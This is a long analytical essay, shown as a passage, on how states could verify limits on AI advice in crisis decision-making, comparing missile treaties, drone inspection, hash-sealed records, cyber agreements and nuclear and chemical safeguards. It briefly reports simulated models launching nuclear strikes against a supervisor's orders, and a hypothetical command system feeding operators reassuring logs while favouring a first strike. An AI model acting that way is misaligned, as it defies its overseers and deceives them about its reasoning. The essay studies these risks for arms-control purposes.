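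The staff could also remove the machine altogether. Nine hours is plenty of time to carry a laptop home, whereas satellites might spot a missile launcher leaving a base. If the staff did this every time, the chance of finding the machine would be zero however many rooms the team inspected. The figures therefore apply best to a large, careless violation, such as ten offices using hidden models every day.

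Clean inspections would do little to reassure the visiting side either. If it put the chance of a hidden workstation at 20 per cent beforehand, four clean visits should lower its estimate only to about 17 per cent. The Los Angeles Times' *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, a commentary on the INF Treaty, predicted that a clean inspection might lead Washington to suspect that the Soviets had hidden the evidence, and concluded that inspections would be most convincing to people who already believed Moscow was complying. That was too pessimistic about missiles, because inspectors at missile bases could identify what was in front of them.

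### Counting warheads through a closed canister

The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the longer-range SS-25. According to the Federation of American Scientists, in another chapter of the same history, the two had similar first stages and travelled in canisters of similar size and weight. American negotiators worried that a canister declared to contain an SS-25 might hide an SS-20. An SS-25 had one warhead and an SS-20 had three. Nuclear warheads give off fast neutrons that pass through the canister, and three warheads produce a different pattern from one, so the negotiators could tell the missiles apart.

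In the summer of 1989, an American team measured both types of missile at two Soviet bases, and its Soviet escorts confirmed the readings, which became the benchmark. At later inspections, the team measured only the outside of each canister while the escorts watched, and both sides recorded the data. A missile passed if its reading was within 50 per cent of the benchmark. Otherwise, the hosts had to open the canister and let the inspectors look inside. The inspectors could also pick one canister at random and have it opened, even if every reading was normal.

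Such a rough measurement was useful because it revealed little else. DeVolpi, a physicist at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, explained why in *Arms Control Treaty Verification* (1989). An image sharp enough to show the size and spacing of a warhead's parts would expose its design, so negotiators would accept only instruments that collected what the treaty required. Because the instrument only had to count to three, it largely avoided the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

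Radiation can also help to show that something is absent. The *Menzingen Verification Experiment Report* (2023) describes an exercise at a Swiss military site in which UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, and its partners acted out an agreement to remove nuclear weapons from storage sites. Their procedures included radiation measurements to confirm that inspected items were not nuclear. The method has also lasted. The American equipment dates from the late 1980s, and according to Sandia Lab News, negotiators later approved it for two further treaties, START and New START.

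A memo has no equivalent of neutrons, since a few minutes of editing can remove the traces of a model's style.

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory point out that experts can independently check a neutron reading against an objective standard, but no comparable test can reveal, before harm occurs, that an AI system will behave dangerously. Some researchers try to work out from a model's internal calculations why it gives a particular answer, but Fujimoto and Benz think these methods are too immature to produce evidence that experts would generally accept.

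Fujimoto and Benz then consider two states that sign an arms agreement while each uses its own model to help make decisions. In simulations they cite, some models escalated suddenly, and some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. They conclude that nobody could realistically enforce an agreement between two such states today. That conclusion is too strong for the reef memo, where the model could not launch anything and a person had to adopt its advice. Their argument applies more directly to a rule that allows only tested models. A model could pass every agreed test and still recommend something reckless in a crisis unlike the tests, and an inspector could not rule that out even with the complete file.

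Their argument also implies a limit on what inspectors can learn from logs. Fujimoto and Benz imagine a nuclear command system that gives its operators reassuring records of security checks while its actual calculations favour a first strike. Real models also write explanations that may not match how they reached an answer. A log therefore shows the reasons the planner read, which may not be why the model recommended the frigates. Fujimoto and Benz want states to negotiate which parts of their systems to share for inspection, including parameters, code, training data and logs. Sharing all of these could help inspectors judge a model, but would not show whether a leader relied on it.

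### What inspectors can check in a drone

Inspection works better when software controls a machine directly. In *AI Verification*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Mittelsteadt (2021) considers how to confirm that no AI can fire a drone's weapons. Reading all the drone's software would take too long and expose too many secrets, so he divides the drone into parts. The country being inspected may keep most of them closed, and inspectors assume that every closed part contains AI. They examine only the part that releases weapons and the paths by which instructions can reach it. The drone passes only if every such instruction must come from a human operator through parts the inspectors have seen.

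Engineers could make the inspectors' job easier by routing every instruction to the weapon through a checkpoint, a program short enough for inspectors to read in full. More crudely, inspectors could open the weapon-release part and look for AI chips, although ordinary processors can also run AI, usually more slowly.

Mittelsteadt warns that such an inspection gives certainty only in the very short term, because the owner can change the software as soon as the inspectors leave. He proposes keeping fingerprints of the approved code to compare on the next visit. He also suggests a sensor that would detect changes in the electromagnetic radiation a computer gives off as it works. In research he cites, a similar technique detected inserted malware more than 99 per cent of the time, but nobody had yet built the sensor he describes.

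These methods could help show that only a person could fire the missiles on the two frigates in the reef case. They would help much less with the decision to send the ships. A leader receives advice through papers, phone calls and informal conversations, any of which may include a model's work. Under Mittelsteadt's rule for closed parts, inspectors would have to assume that AI had contributed to any advice they could not trace, so almost any leader would fail inspection.

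A ministry could still borrow the idea of a checkpoint by setting aside one room without phones, network connections or any computer more capable than a basic word processor, where officers would write the human option from printed reports. Inspectors could search that room far more thoroughly than they could search 400 rooms. They could then confirm that the room had no model in it, but not that the officers hadn't read a model's summary before they went in.

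### How to seal a record

A ministry that will not let inspectors watch its staff work could give them evidence to check later. The fingerprints mentioned above are what cryptographers call hashes. Mittelsteadt's example is the Book of Genesis, whose nearly 40,000 words become a string of 64 characters. Nobody can work backwards from the string to the text, so a ministry could use a hash to seal a draft as follows:

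1. When an officer finishes a draft, the computer adds a long random number and computes the hash of the two together.
2. The ministry sends the hash to its rival or to a third party, which notes the time of arrival.
3. The ministry keeps the draft and the random number secret.
4. If it later agrees to open the record, it hands over both. The other side recomputes the hash and compares it with the one it received.

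A match shows that the ministry had that exact text when it sent the hash. The random number prevents the rival from guessing the text before it is revealed. Without it, if a record said only "send two frigates", the rival could compute the hashes of a few likely orders and see which one matched.

*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) shows how to seal many records at once and open them separately. The scheme is designed for North Korea, which might fear that a full list of its nuclear sites would serve as a list of targets. The government would seal the complete list at the start of negotiations and reveal sites one at a time as the talks progressed. To seal the list, it would hash each record, then combine the hashes in pairs repeatedly until one remained, and give only that hash to the other side.

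With 1,024 drafts, a ministry would need ten rounds of pairing. To prove later that one draft was among them, it would hand over that draft, its random number and ten other hashes, which would reveal nothing about the other 1,023 drafts. Each new batch could also include the hash of the previous one, so the ministry could not change earlier records without being detected. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) develops a similar system for weapons inventories, in which each party can challenge the other's past commitments.

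A burst of hashes could reveal a crisis, just as hourly request counts could. The ministry could avoid this by sending one combined hash every ten minutes, day and night, whether or not anyone had written anything. It could then prove when a draft existed only to within ten minutes.

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed sealed records for autonomous weapons several years before the North Korean scheme, in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), a working paper of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. They consider a treaty that allows remotely controlled weapons but bans weapons that choose and attack targets on their own. They think it is virtually impossible to verify that a weapon's software has no option to do this, so they want to verify human control of each attack instead.

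Each operator's console would have a "glass box", with hardware and software open to examination. When the operator ordered an attack, the console would save what was on the screen, video of the operator's hands, the command, and codes identifying the operator and the commander. The state would keep this record. The box would store only the record's hash and the time, which inspectors from a treaty organisation would collect on regular visits. A second box on the weapon would record the moment of firing, which would have to come after the order. If anyone later suspected that the weapon had acted alone, the organisation could ask the state to open the record. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, adds that inspectors might also open a quota of records at random.

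Gubrud and Altmann also set a standard that covers the staff work done before a decision. A commander should have enough information to judge a target without relying on a machine's assessment or on data a machine has already processed. Their boxes could not verify this, because video can show which screen the commander was looking at but not which part of it changed the commander's mind. They acknowledge that even proving that a particular person gave the command is difficult.

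### Did the human option come first?

Governments that agree to limit AI advice could use the same method to check that an officer wrote an option before the model proposed any. In the reef case, suppose an officer finishes a half-page at 5:10 proposing that the ministry ask the other coastguard about a steering failure before moving any ships. The ministry seals the page and sends off the hash. At 5:40, the planner asks the model for its options, and the ministry seals those too. If the ministry opens both records a year later, the two arrival times show that the officer's page existed half an hour before the planner made the request.

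A server with secure chips could make the order even clearer. It would not propose options until someone entered the hash of a human-written one, and it would include that hash in the signed certificate for its answer. Nobody can compute the hash of an option that hasn't been written yet, so the certificate would show that the human's option came before the model's answer, even if the ministry's clocks were wrong.

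Neither version shows whether the officer wrote the page or copied it from a chatbot on a private phone. The ministry could record the officer typing, much as Gubrud and Altmann propose filming an operator's hands. Someone composing a page usually pauses, deletes and changes direction, while someone copying one tends to type steadily. But a careful cheat could imitate the pauses, and an officer who had read a model's answer beforehand could pause naturally while rewriting it from memory.

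The sealed page might also predate the crisis. Philippe and colleagues would have the outside party supply a fresh random number for each seal. This proves that the state computed the hash after receiving the number, but not that anyone wrote the text after that. Hurried staff could keep standard human options on file, such as "seek clarification through diplomatic channels", and seal a new copy in every crisis. This would satisfy the rule about order but give the leader nothing useful to compare with the model's proposal.

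A more deliberate trick would be to seal 20 different human options and later open whichever looked best. Philippe and colleagues' scheme prevents something similar by laying a grid over the map of North Korea. Each of the 151,200 grid points has exactly one place in the sealed list, where the government must commit to either a site or nothing. Negotiators could likewise number every crisis paper and allow one human option for each.

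Unnumbered papers would remain a problem. In the North Korean scheme, if American intelligence noticed suspicious activity somewhere, Washington could name the location and ask North Korea to show whether it was on the sealed list. If it wasn't, inspectors would have to visit. In the reef case, a rival that saw two frigates leave port could similarly ask for the sealed record behind that order. But it would see nothing to make it ask about a decision to keep the ships in harbour, or about a model's summary that a leader read and ignored.

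### Would a government open its crisis records?

How well sealed records would work depends largely on how willing governments are to open them. Each side would probably insist on a right to refuse, since some crisis papers could expose a spy or a broken code. Suppose a ministry produces 40 crisis papers a year and its rival may open four chosen at random. If one of the 40 breaks the rule, the rival has a 10 per cent chance of opening it. If the ministry may refuse even one request a year, it can withhold that paper, and the chance falls to zero.

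The rival could treat every refusal as a violation, but an honest ministry would also want to refuse if the draw selected its most sensitive crisis. It would then look guilty for protecting a secret, as Iraq did when it obstructed inspectors near Saddam Hussein's palaces. A government that expected this would be reluctant to sign.

Some papers would be less dangerous to open after a delay. A ship's position loses its value within days, and a negotiating plan loses its value once the talks end. Papers that reveal a source or listening method can stay sensitive for decades, because a ministry may still be using it. The American records of the 1963 test-ban talks show that governments do eventually publish frank accounts of what their leaders said. But those records took decades to appear, when Kennedy and Khrushchev were long dead, and Washington chose what to release.

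A delay of one or two years might be a workable compromise for less sensitive papers. It would give leaders who expected to still be in office some reason to follow the rule, and give both governments evidence for deciding whether to renew the agreement. The evidence would still come too late to help during the crisis.

A third party could help in two ways. It could store the hashes, which requires little trust. Gubrud and Altmann point out that anyone who stole such a collection would get only strings of gibberish. The third party could also read the opened papers on the rival's behalf and report only whether the staff had followed the rule. That would require much more trust, because the host would have to trust the readers not to leak, and the rival would have to trust their verdict. Daley suggests a jointly trusted panel for a different task, testing claims about how states might evade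 monitoring, and warns that the panel could not reassure both sides if either distrusted it.

The readers might not need to see much. With the server described above, the rival could use the hashes and the certificate alone to check that some text had existed before the model's answer, but not what the text was about. A panel working inside the host's building could open the officer's half-page, confirm that it was a serious proposal about the same crisis, and leave the intercepted radio calls and embassy cables sealed. That is a much smaller request than opening the whole file, and some governments might accept it for minor incidents. The panel would still have to take the officer's word that no model had suggested the proposal.

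## What does experience with cyber agreements show?

Governments have already tried to limit the tools they use to break into each other's networks, which, like AI advisers, are software that runs on ordinary computers in secret offices. Russia and the United States began discussing limits on these tools around 2010. *What does cyber arms control look like?* (Futter, 2020) reports that Russia wanted an international treaty, while the United States wanted closer cooperation between police forces. The talks produced no treaty limiting cyberweapons. In 2015, however, the United States and China promised each other not to steal trade secrets by hacking, and outsiders could partly check whether they kept that promise.

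### Why inspectors can't count cyberweapons

An inspector who watches an officer delete a piece of attack software cannot tell how many copies remain. Arms control agreements have usually relied on checking where weapons are, how many exist, whether some measurable property stays below a threshold, and who sells them to whom. In *Verification in Cyberspace*, Reinhold and Reuter (2024) explain that most of these checks fail for software because anyone can copy a file perfectly, split it between computers in several countries, or hide it in what looks like empty disk space.

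Defenders also need the tools that attackers use. Companies hire specialists to break into their own networks and find weak points, so an inspector who finds an attack program on a military computer has not proved a violation. Most attacks, including those that analysts attribute to states, use widely available software.

In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, added "intrusion software" to their export control list. They defined it by what a program can do, not by the harm its user intends. According to Reinhold and Reuter (2024), in *Arms Control and Its Applicability to Cyberspace*, each member decides for itself how to apply the rule, and critics fear that strict controls would obstruct legitimate security research.

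Disclosure can also destroy a cyberweapon. The most prized cyberweapons exploit a zero-day, a flaw that the target software's maker does not know about. Such a weapon can stay useful for years (6.9 on average, in a RAND study that Reinhold and Reuter cite), but the maker can repair the flaw after learning of it. A state that showed its rival a zero-day might therefore lose the weapon within days, whereas a missile still works after an inspector has counted it. AI advice is easier in this respect because a language model keeps working when a rival learns that a ministry uses it, although the rival may then study the same model for weaknesses.

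Borghard and Lonergan (2018), in *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?*, add that states cannot compare their strength, because many cyberweapons work only against one particular system. States also cannot predict what new techniques will do, so an agreement might be out of date almost as soon as they signed it. Borghard and Lonergan, then research fellows at the US Army's cyber institute, also see monitoring and punishment as obstacles.

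Monitors would need access to all of a government's networks, since its staff could write malicious software on any of them. That access would show the monitors where the networks were vulnerable, so the inspection might itself break the agreement. A state could try to check by spying instead, but unlike taking satellite pictures, this would require breaking into the other state's networks. The victim cannot tell whether the intruder came to check compliance, steal secrets or prepare an attack, and may respond as if to an attack.

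A state that discovers a violation must work out who was responsible (attribution) and convince the other parties. It must then respond proportionately, perhaps long after the event and to damage that was only virtual.

The argument about access applies almost unchanged to AI advice, because a search for hidden models would also expose a ministry's networks. The argument about relative strength matters less, because a rule such as disclosing model-drafted text does not require the two sides to have equally good models. Punishment is simpler in one way, because a state that catches its rival breaking the agreement can start using its own models again.

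### What specialists recommend

For *Challenges for Cyber Arms Control*, Reinhold, Pleil and Reuter (2023) interviewed experts about these difficulties. They worked from prepared questions about the main obstacles, who could monitor an agreement, and which methods might transfer from the treaty banning chemical weapons. They then sorted passages from the interviews by topics such as dual use, attribution and verification.

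The obstacles they analysed include the technology's civilian uses and rapid change, the spread of tools, the role of private companies, and the difficulty of defining a weapon or identifying an attacker. One expert doubted that governments would give up the advantages of hacking. Another pointed out that a military chemical programme has to make hundreds or thousands of tonnes of poison and fill munitions with it, whereas a cyber programme "could literally be one laptop". A language-model adviser could also run on one laptop.

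One expert recommended "behavioral regulation, not technology regulation". ESMT Berlin, the business school where Pleil works, gave the same advice in the title of its announcement, *Sanction the use of cyberweapons, not the weapons themselves* (2024). Interviews like these show the range of views among specialists but are a poor measure of how many hold each view. The interviewers had also suggested the idea themselves, by describing how the chemical treaty focuses on purpose and asking whether that would help with cyberweapons. One expert objected that nobody can judge the purpose of an attack without finding out who was behind it.

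Futter, who studies nuclear weapons and cyber threats at the University of Leicester, gives similar advice for different reasons. He thinks a general treaty on cyberweapons is unrealistic, and would start with a specific danger and then look for a rule that might reduce it. States could declare certain targets or actions off limits, and threaten a serious response to attacks on, for example, hospitals or the systems that control nuclear weapons. Some of these rules might be formal, while others could be private understandings or restraint that each side keeps up only while the other does. Futter takes this broad view of arms control from Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, American strategists who wrote in the 1960s.

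His approach allows progress on some issues even if talks on others fail. It also relies less on verification but doesn't make it easier, and Futter acknowledges that cheating would remain hard to detect and punish. He suggests that governments might have to overlook spying and the theft of business secrets to make progress on graver risks, but such theft is what the United States and China chose to address in 2015.

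### Measuring networks from outside

Reinhold and Reuter still see some hope for technical verification. They think thresholds are the most promising of the four traditional checks, because how and how much a state uses computers matters more than whether it owns them. Monitors could measure a facility's power supply, cooling, network capacity, outside connections and technical staff. A sudden change might reveal a new cyber unit. In 2013, the security company Mandiant used the growth of network capacity as one clue when it traced years of hacking to a Chinese army unit.

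Monitors could learn more by logging which networks a facility contacts, when, and how much data passes, without reading the contents. They could also look for services that hide a user's location and for patterns that match known attacks. Many data centres already collect such records for their own security. To stop the host from altering a log, each entry would depend cryptographically on the one before, like the chained hashes that could seal a ministry's drafts. To protect secrets, the log could identify only the network involved, not the individual computer.

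Storing the logs strengthens the proposal. An attack through an unknown flaw would escape notice at first, but analysts could still find evidence of it by searching the logs again once the flaw became public.

Reinhold and Reuter acknowledge that researchers have yet to establish how well such measurements would work or how to stop states from evading them. A fixed power limit would also allow more computing as hardware improves. In their example, a facility limited to 10 kilowatts could do far more computing after several years of progress. For AI advice, that limit would be too loose from the start. Ten kilowatts can run a server with eight AI chips, which by most of the estimates given earlier is enough computing power for the routine requests of 5,000 officials.

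More basically, traffic logs kept at a network's exits would miss requests to a language model on a ministry's own server. A remote attack on another country, by contrast, normally has to leave the attacker's networks, so a monitor at the exits has some chance of recording it. Reinhold (2024), in *Towards a Peaceful Development of Cyberspace*, even proposes a way for a state to prove that it took no part in a cyber conflict.

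### The pledge of September 2015

In 2015 the American government was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies and individuals over the theft of trade secrets. Xi visited Washington that September, and he and President Barack Obama announced a common understanding that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking (White House, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China*, 2015). The ban covered trade secrets and other confidential business information, but only if the thief acted "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors" (quoted in Conventus Law, 2015).

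Both governments therefore remained free to hack for military or political intelligence. They could also deny responsibility for thieves they had not knowingly supported. Obama said the United States did not engage in commercial cyber theft, so by his account the promise required only China to change.

The two sides also agreed to respond promptly to requests for information and help with malicious cyber activity. Senior officials would meet twice a year to review how quickly and well each side had responded, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. There were no inspections, and no outside body would rule on violations. Obama asked, "are words followed by actions?" and left open the possibility of sanctions, as NDTV's *Obama Announces Understanding With China's Xi on Cyber Espionage* reported.

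The best-known attempt to answer his question came the following June from FireEye, an American security company. *Redline Drawn* (2016) covers 262 successful intrusions since early 2013 by 72 groups that FireEye believed were based in China or worked for its interests. Of these intrusions, 182 were against American organisations. Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* gives the monthly totals as more than 70 in April 2014, 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016.

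Hacking continued between September 2015 and June 2016, when FireEye saw 13 groups break into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. In 2013 it had tracked about 60 to 70 Chinese groups, one of its analysts said in FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Still, Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), a Reuters report, said security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its promise.

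### Did the pledge cause the fall?

The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye attributed it partly to Xi, who was bringing military hacking under tighter central control and punishing officials who used state resources for their own ends. It also cited reports by researchers and journalists that exposed Chinese operations, and the charges American prosecutors brought against five Chinese army officers in May 2014.

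Goldsmith (2016), *U.S. Attribution of China's Cyber-Theft Aids Xi's Centralization and Anti-Corruption Efforts*, connects these causes. Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who had been sceptical of the pledge, suggests that American accusations helped Xi by revealing what parts of his own government were doing. On this reading, the two governments were in effect cooperating against hackers whom Xi also wanted to control.

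Segal (2016), in *Cyber Week in Review*, offers less comforting explanations: the hackers may have become better at avoiding FireEye's detection or more selective about their targets, or the targets may have improved their defences. He adds that a count of intrusions could not show whether the pledge was being kept, because the pledge concerned theft for commercial advantage. That would require evidence of whether the stolen secrets were reaching Chinese companies.

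The decline in intrusions began before the pledge, which weakens the case that the pledge caused it, but the negotiations may have had some effect. There were still 40 intrusions in July 2015, and Goldsmith reads FireEye's chart as showing fewer than ten a month from that autumn. So a large part of the fall came within a few months of the summit, when Washington was threatening sanctions. FireEye noticed a drop just before Xi's visit and thought Beijing might have arranged it to avoid bad publicity.

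American officials later concluded that any Chinese restraint had not lasted. In November 2018, the Office of the U.S. Trade Representative's *Update Concerning China's Acts, Policies and Practices Related to Technology Transfer* found that China was still conducting and supporting cyber theft from American companies. According to FreightWaves, the office said the thefts had "increased in frequency and sophistication" since March of that year.

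The office had a stake in the dispute, because it had used its earlier findings to justify tariffs on about $250 billion of Chinese goods. China rejected those findings. But the update also cited criminal cases over aerospace and semiconductor technology, and a rise in 2018 does not rule out a real fall by 2016. There was probably a temporary reduction with several causes, and the pledge may have been a minor one.

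### What the victims could see

People could have this argument because hackers leave evidence on their victims' computers. FireEye collected its data from customers' networks, so it did not need Beijing's permission. An American company that found an intruder could call investigators the same day, and the American government could compare the case with others.

The victims' evidence established only some of the facts needed to show a breach of the pledge. To link a group to China, analysts look at clues such as the language settings in its software, its working hours and the servers it uses. A careful attacker can fake some of these. Even a firm link to China does not show whether the government knowingly supported the group, since the hackers there include soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals. The purpose of a theft is just as hard to establish. One group collected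 files on navigation software from an American technology company, but such software has both military and commercial uses. FireEye's analysts wrote that they often could not classify a theft without knowing where the data ended up.

*China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain*, a commentary by the law firm Akin Gump, notes of the pledge that publishing proof of a theft might compromise intelligence sources. Publishing a stolen log of requests to a model might do the same.

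An example with invented numbers shows why partial evidence was still useful. Suppose victims notice 60 per cent of thefts and investigators trace 70 per cent of those to a group in China. Suppose they can then show government support in half of the traced cases, and a commercial purpose in half of what remains. The chance of proving a violation in any one theft is

0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 10 per cent.

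If China carried out 50 such thefts in a year, the United States could expect to prove about five. The chance of proving at least one would be above 99 per cent if the cases were independent. The United States could therefore miss most of the thefts and still recognise a campaign.

### Restricting actions instead of tools

The pledge followed the specialists' advice, since it let China keep its hacking tools and prohibited one use of them. Most of the five possible limits on AI advice work the same way. A ban on models in nuclear planning, for instance, lets a ministry own any number of models and restricts only how its staff use them. But checking how staff use the models usually requires access to the ministry.

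The recommendation works for hacking because the prohibited action takes place on someone else's computer. When an officer asks a model for advice, no foreign computer is affected. The rival is affected only by the decision that follows, which the leader might have made without the model.

In the reef case, the rival sees two frigates leave port. Suppose that leaders who rely on a model send ships in 60 per cent of such crises, and leaders who don't in 50 per cent. If the rival initially thought it equally likely that a model was or wasn't involved, seeing the frigates should raise its estimate that one was from 50 to only about 55 per cent. The rival also can't combine evidence from 50 similar cases a year, as the victims of hacking could, because serious crises are rare and differ from one another.

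Some model-written text reaches the other state, for example in a diplomatic note, but the style of a single edited page is weak evidence. Most advice also never leaves the government that asked for it.

| | Cyber operations | Advisory use |
|---|---|---|
| What the rule limits | Attacks on certain targets, or theft for certain purposes | Use of a model in certain staff work, or without certain safeguards |
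| Who sees a violation | The victim, if it notices the intrusion | Usually only the staff who use the model |
| How others attribute it | Technical traces, patterns across many cases, and intelligence | Logs, witnesses or spies, because the resulting decision says little about its source |
| Breakout time | Seconds if the attacker already has access, otherwise the time needed to get in | Seconds or minutes if the model and trained staff are ready |
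| What inspection would expose | Weak points in networks, and secret tools that lose their value | Intelligence sources, and the options and worries of leaders |

Two rivals could apply the specialists' advice differently, by restricting the military moves that bad advice might lead to. They might agree to keep warships at least 50 kilometres from a collision for the first 24 hours, unless the ships are rescuing people. Radar or satellites could reveal a violation whether a model, an officer or the leader had suggested sending the ships. In the reef case, the rule would have given the staff a day to find the garbled radio call.

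Such a rule would leave both sides free to use AI advice as much as they liked. It would also restrain a leader who had good reasons to act quickly. And it would cover only the moves that negotiators had thought of, so a model's mistake could still lead to a cyberattack, an ultimatum or a decision to ignore a real warning.

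## What do biological, chemical and nuclear controls show?

Vaynman and Volpe compared 24 military technologies, including early firearms, hypersonic missiles and cyberweapons, to explain why states can limit some and not others. Almost all of them also have civilian uses. Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons share their raw materials with peaceful industries, much as an AI crisis adviser shares its software with an office assistant. Negotiators have spent decades looking for ways to deal with this overlap.

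### Hard to tell apart and found everywhere

Vaynman and Volpe define a technology's distinguishability as how easily an outsider can tell its military use from its civilian use. A battleship looks very different from a cargo ship, but many military drones look the same as commercial ones. Vaynman and Volpe judge distinguishability by a technology's physical appearance, how far its military and civilian development overlap, where and how states deploy it, and how quickly a civilian version could become a weapon. When distinguishability is low, a state can cheat without hiding the technology, so its rival needs to monitor it more closely.

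The other property is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. It tends to be high when a technology has many uses and another copy costs little. Integration makes monitoring more dangerous for the host, because inspectors examining one thing can also learn about others that depend on it. Inspectors at a drone factory, for example, may learn the weak points of drones that the treaty doesn't cover, whereas those at a nuclear power station learn little about the host's tanks.

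| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since 1970: treaties with various kinds of monitoring | Warships and tanks: treaties that rely on spying or restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: a treaty with intrusive inspections | Anti-satellite weapons and cyberweapons: no treaties |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner the "dead zone". A state there needs intrusive inspections to catch its rival cheating, but can't safely accept them itself. Coe and Vaynman had already described this conflict between transparency and security, and Vaynman and Volpe explain why some technologies make it worse.

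The United States and the Soviet Union began talks on banning anti-satellite weapons in 1978. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the American space shuttle, because a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The Americans regarded the shuttle as civilian but struggled to find a way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that disclosing the information needed for verification could "create an unacceptable risk". Three rounds of talks in ten years ended without a ban.

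To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe scored each technology on both properties and compared the scores with the history of attempts to limit it. Because some technologies changed over time, the comparison covered 29 episodes. They found strong support for the theory in 23 episodes, moderate support in one, and no clear evidence either way in five.

The most persuasive episodes are those in which a single technology changed over time. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched spacecraft and missiles with the same boosters from the same sites, and talks on freezing missile numbers failed. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets were larger and visibly different, and the two sides reached an agreement. Vaynman and Volpe accept Coe and Vaynman's argument that spy satellites helped, but cite American intelligence reports to show that the missiles had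 also become easier to recognise.

The scoring leaves room for judgement, however. Chemical technology and modern biotechnology receive the same scores, because both have few military uses and many civilian ones, and the two kinds of use are hard to tell apart. Yet Vaynman and Volpe put chemistry among the technologies that states can inspect and biotechnology in the dead zone, a split that happens to match existing treaties. They also left out technologies that only support weapons, such as communications, so software that advises a staff would not have qualified. They explain that no treaties limit these technologies, so including them would have made the evidence for the dead zone look even stronger, but that states may simply have had little to gain from such treaties. Nobody has therefore tested the theory's prediction about AI advice on anything similar.

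### Counting nuclear material

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids most of its members to build nuclear weapons but allows them to enrich uranium and run reactors. The same enrichment plant can produce uranium for power-station fuel or for the core of a bomb, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps accounts of the material. It measures the material in "significant quantities". Its 2022 safeguards glossary defines one significant quantity as the approximate amount from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded".

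| Material | Significant quantity | Time to turn it into metal bomb parts | Goal for detecting a sudden diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from other forms | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same | One month |
| Plutonium in used fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

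The detection goals come from the 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary, which allows longer detection times for states that the agency has already cleared of undeclared nuclear activity. The significant quantities include an allowance for manufacturing losses. *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, questions the common view that a significant quantity is the contents of one Nagasaki-type bomb.

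Even with nuclear checks, governments have tolerated a gap in timing for decades. A state that stole plutonium metal just after a check, and had every other component ready, could finish the metal parts in ten days, almost three weeks before the detection goal required anyone to notice.

The agency's statistical targets are much better than anything proposed for AI advice. The 2001 glossary sets the chance of detecting missing material at 90 per cent where the agency wants high confidence and 20 per cent where it accepts low confidence, with false alarms usually at 5 per cent or less. If the chance of a violation is 20 per cent before anyone looks, an alarm under the higher target would raise it to about 82 per cent, and no alarm would lower it to under 3 per cent. The hypothetical monitors in the earlier example moved the estimate only to 43 per cent with an alarm and 16 per cent without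 one.

Those targets apply to material that a state has declared. In the early 1990s inspectors discovered that some states, including Iraq, had undeclared material at undeclared sites. The agency has since tried to check that declarations are complete as well as correct, and the 1997 Model Additional Protocol gave it wider access in states that accept the protocol. Work with uranium or plutonium also leaves particles that inspectors can collect on a cloth and analyse in a laboratory, but using a language model leaves no such residue.

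Vaynman and Volpe argue that states accepted such close inspection because nuclear technology has few uses and stands apart from the rest of the armed forces. In 1967 West German officials feared that the Soviet Union would use inspectors for industrial espionage, but they mentioned no military risk beyond the nuclear industry. They also saw a benefit, because inspections would show Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb.

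The United States and China have accepted much less inspection than countries that promised not to have nuclear weapons. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* explains that the five nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty have voluntary agreements, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency checks selected facilities and the state may withdraw material from safeguards. The agency has never had to inspect the planning offices of a nuclear power.

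### Chemical weapons: purpose in the law, lists at the plant

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and amount that fit that purpose. Police may therefore use tear gas against rioters, but soldiers may not use it as a method of warfare.

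Because inspectors can't see what an owner intends, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects plants that handle chemicals on three agreed lists, along with some other large chemical plants. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in some inks and is one chemical step from mustard gas. Governments must declare any plant that handles more than a tonne of it a year. A plant that handles more than ten tonnes is subject to inspection, in which inspectors compare its records and equipment with what the government declared. During the treaty negotiations, chemical companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets.

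A list covers only what its drafters thought to include. The Novichok nerve agent used in the 2018 attack in Salisbury, England, was not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists. Britain blames Russia, which denies responsibility. Using the agent was still illegal because the convention defines chemical weapons by their purpose, but routine inspectors had no duty to look for it until member states extended the lists in 2019.

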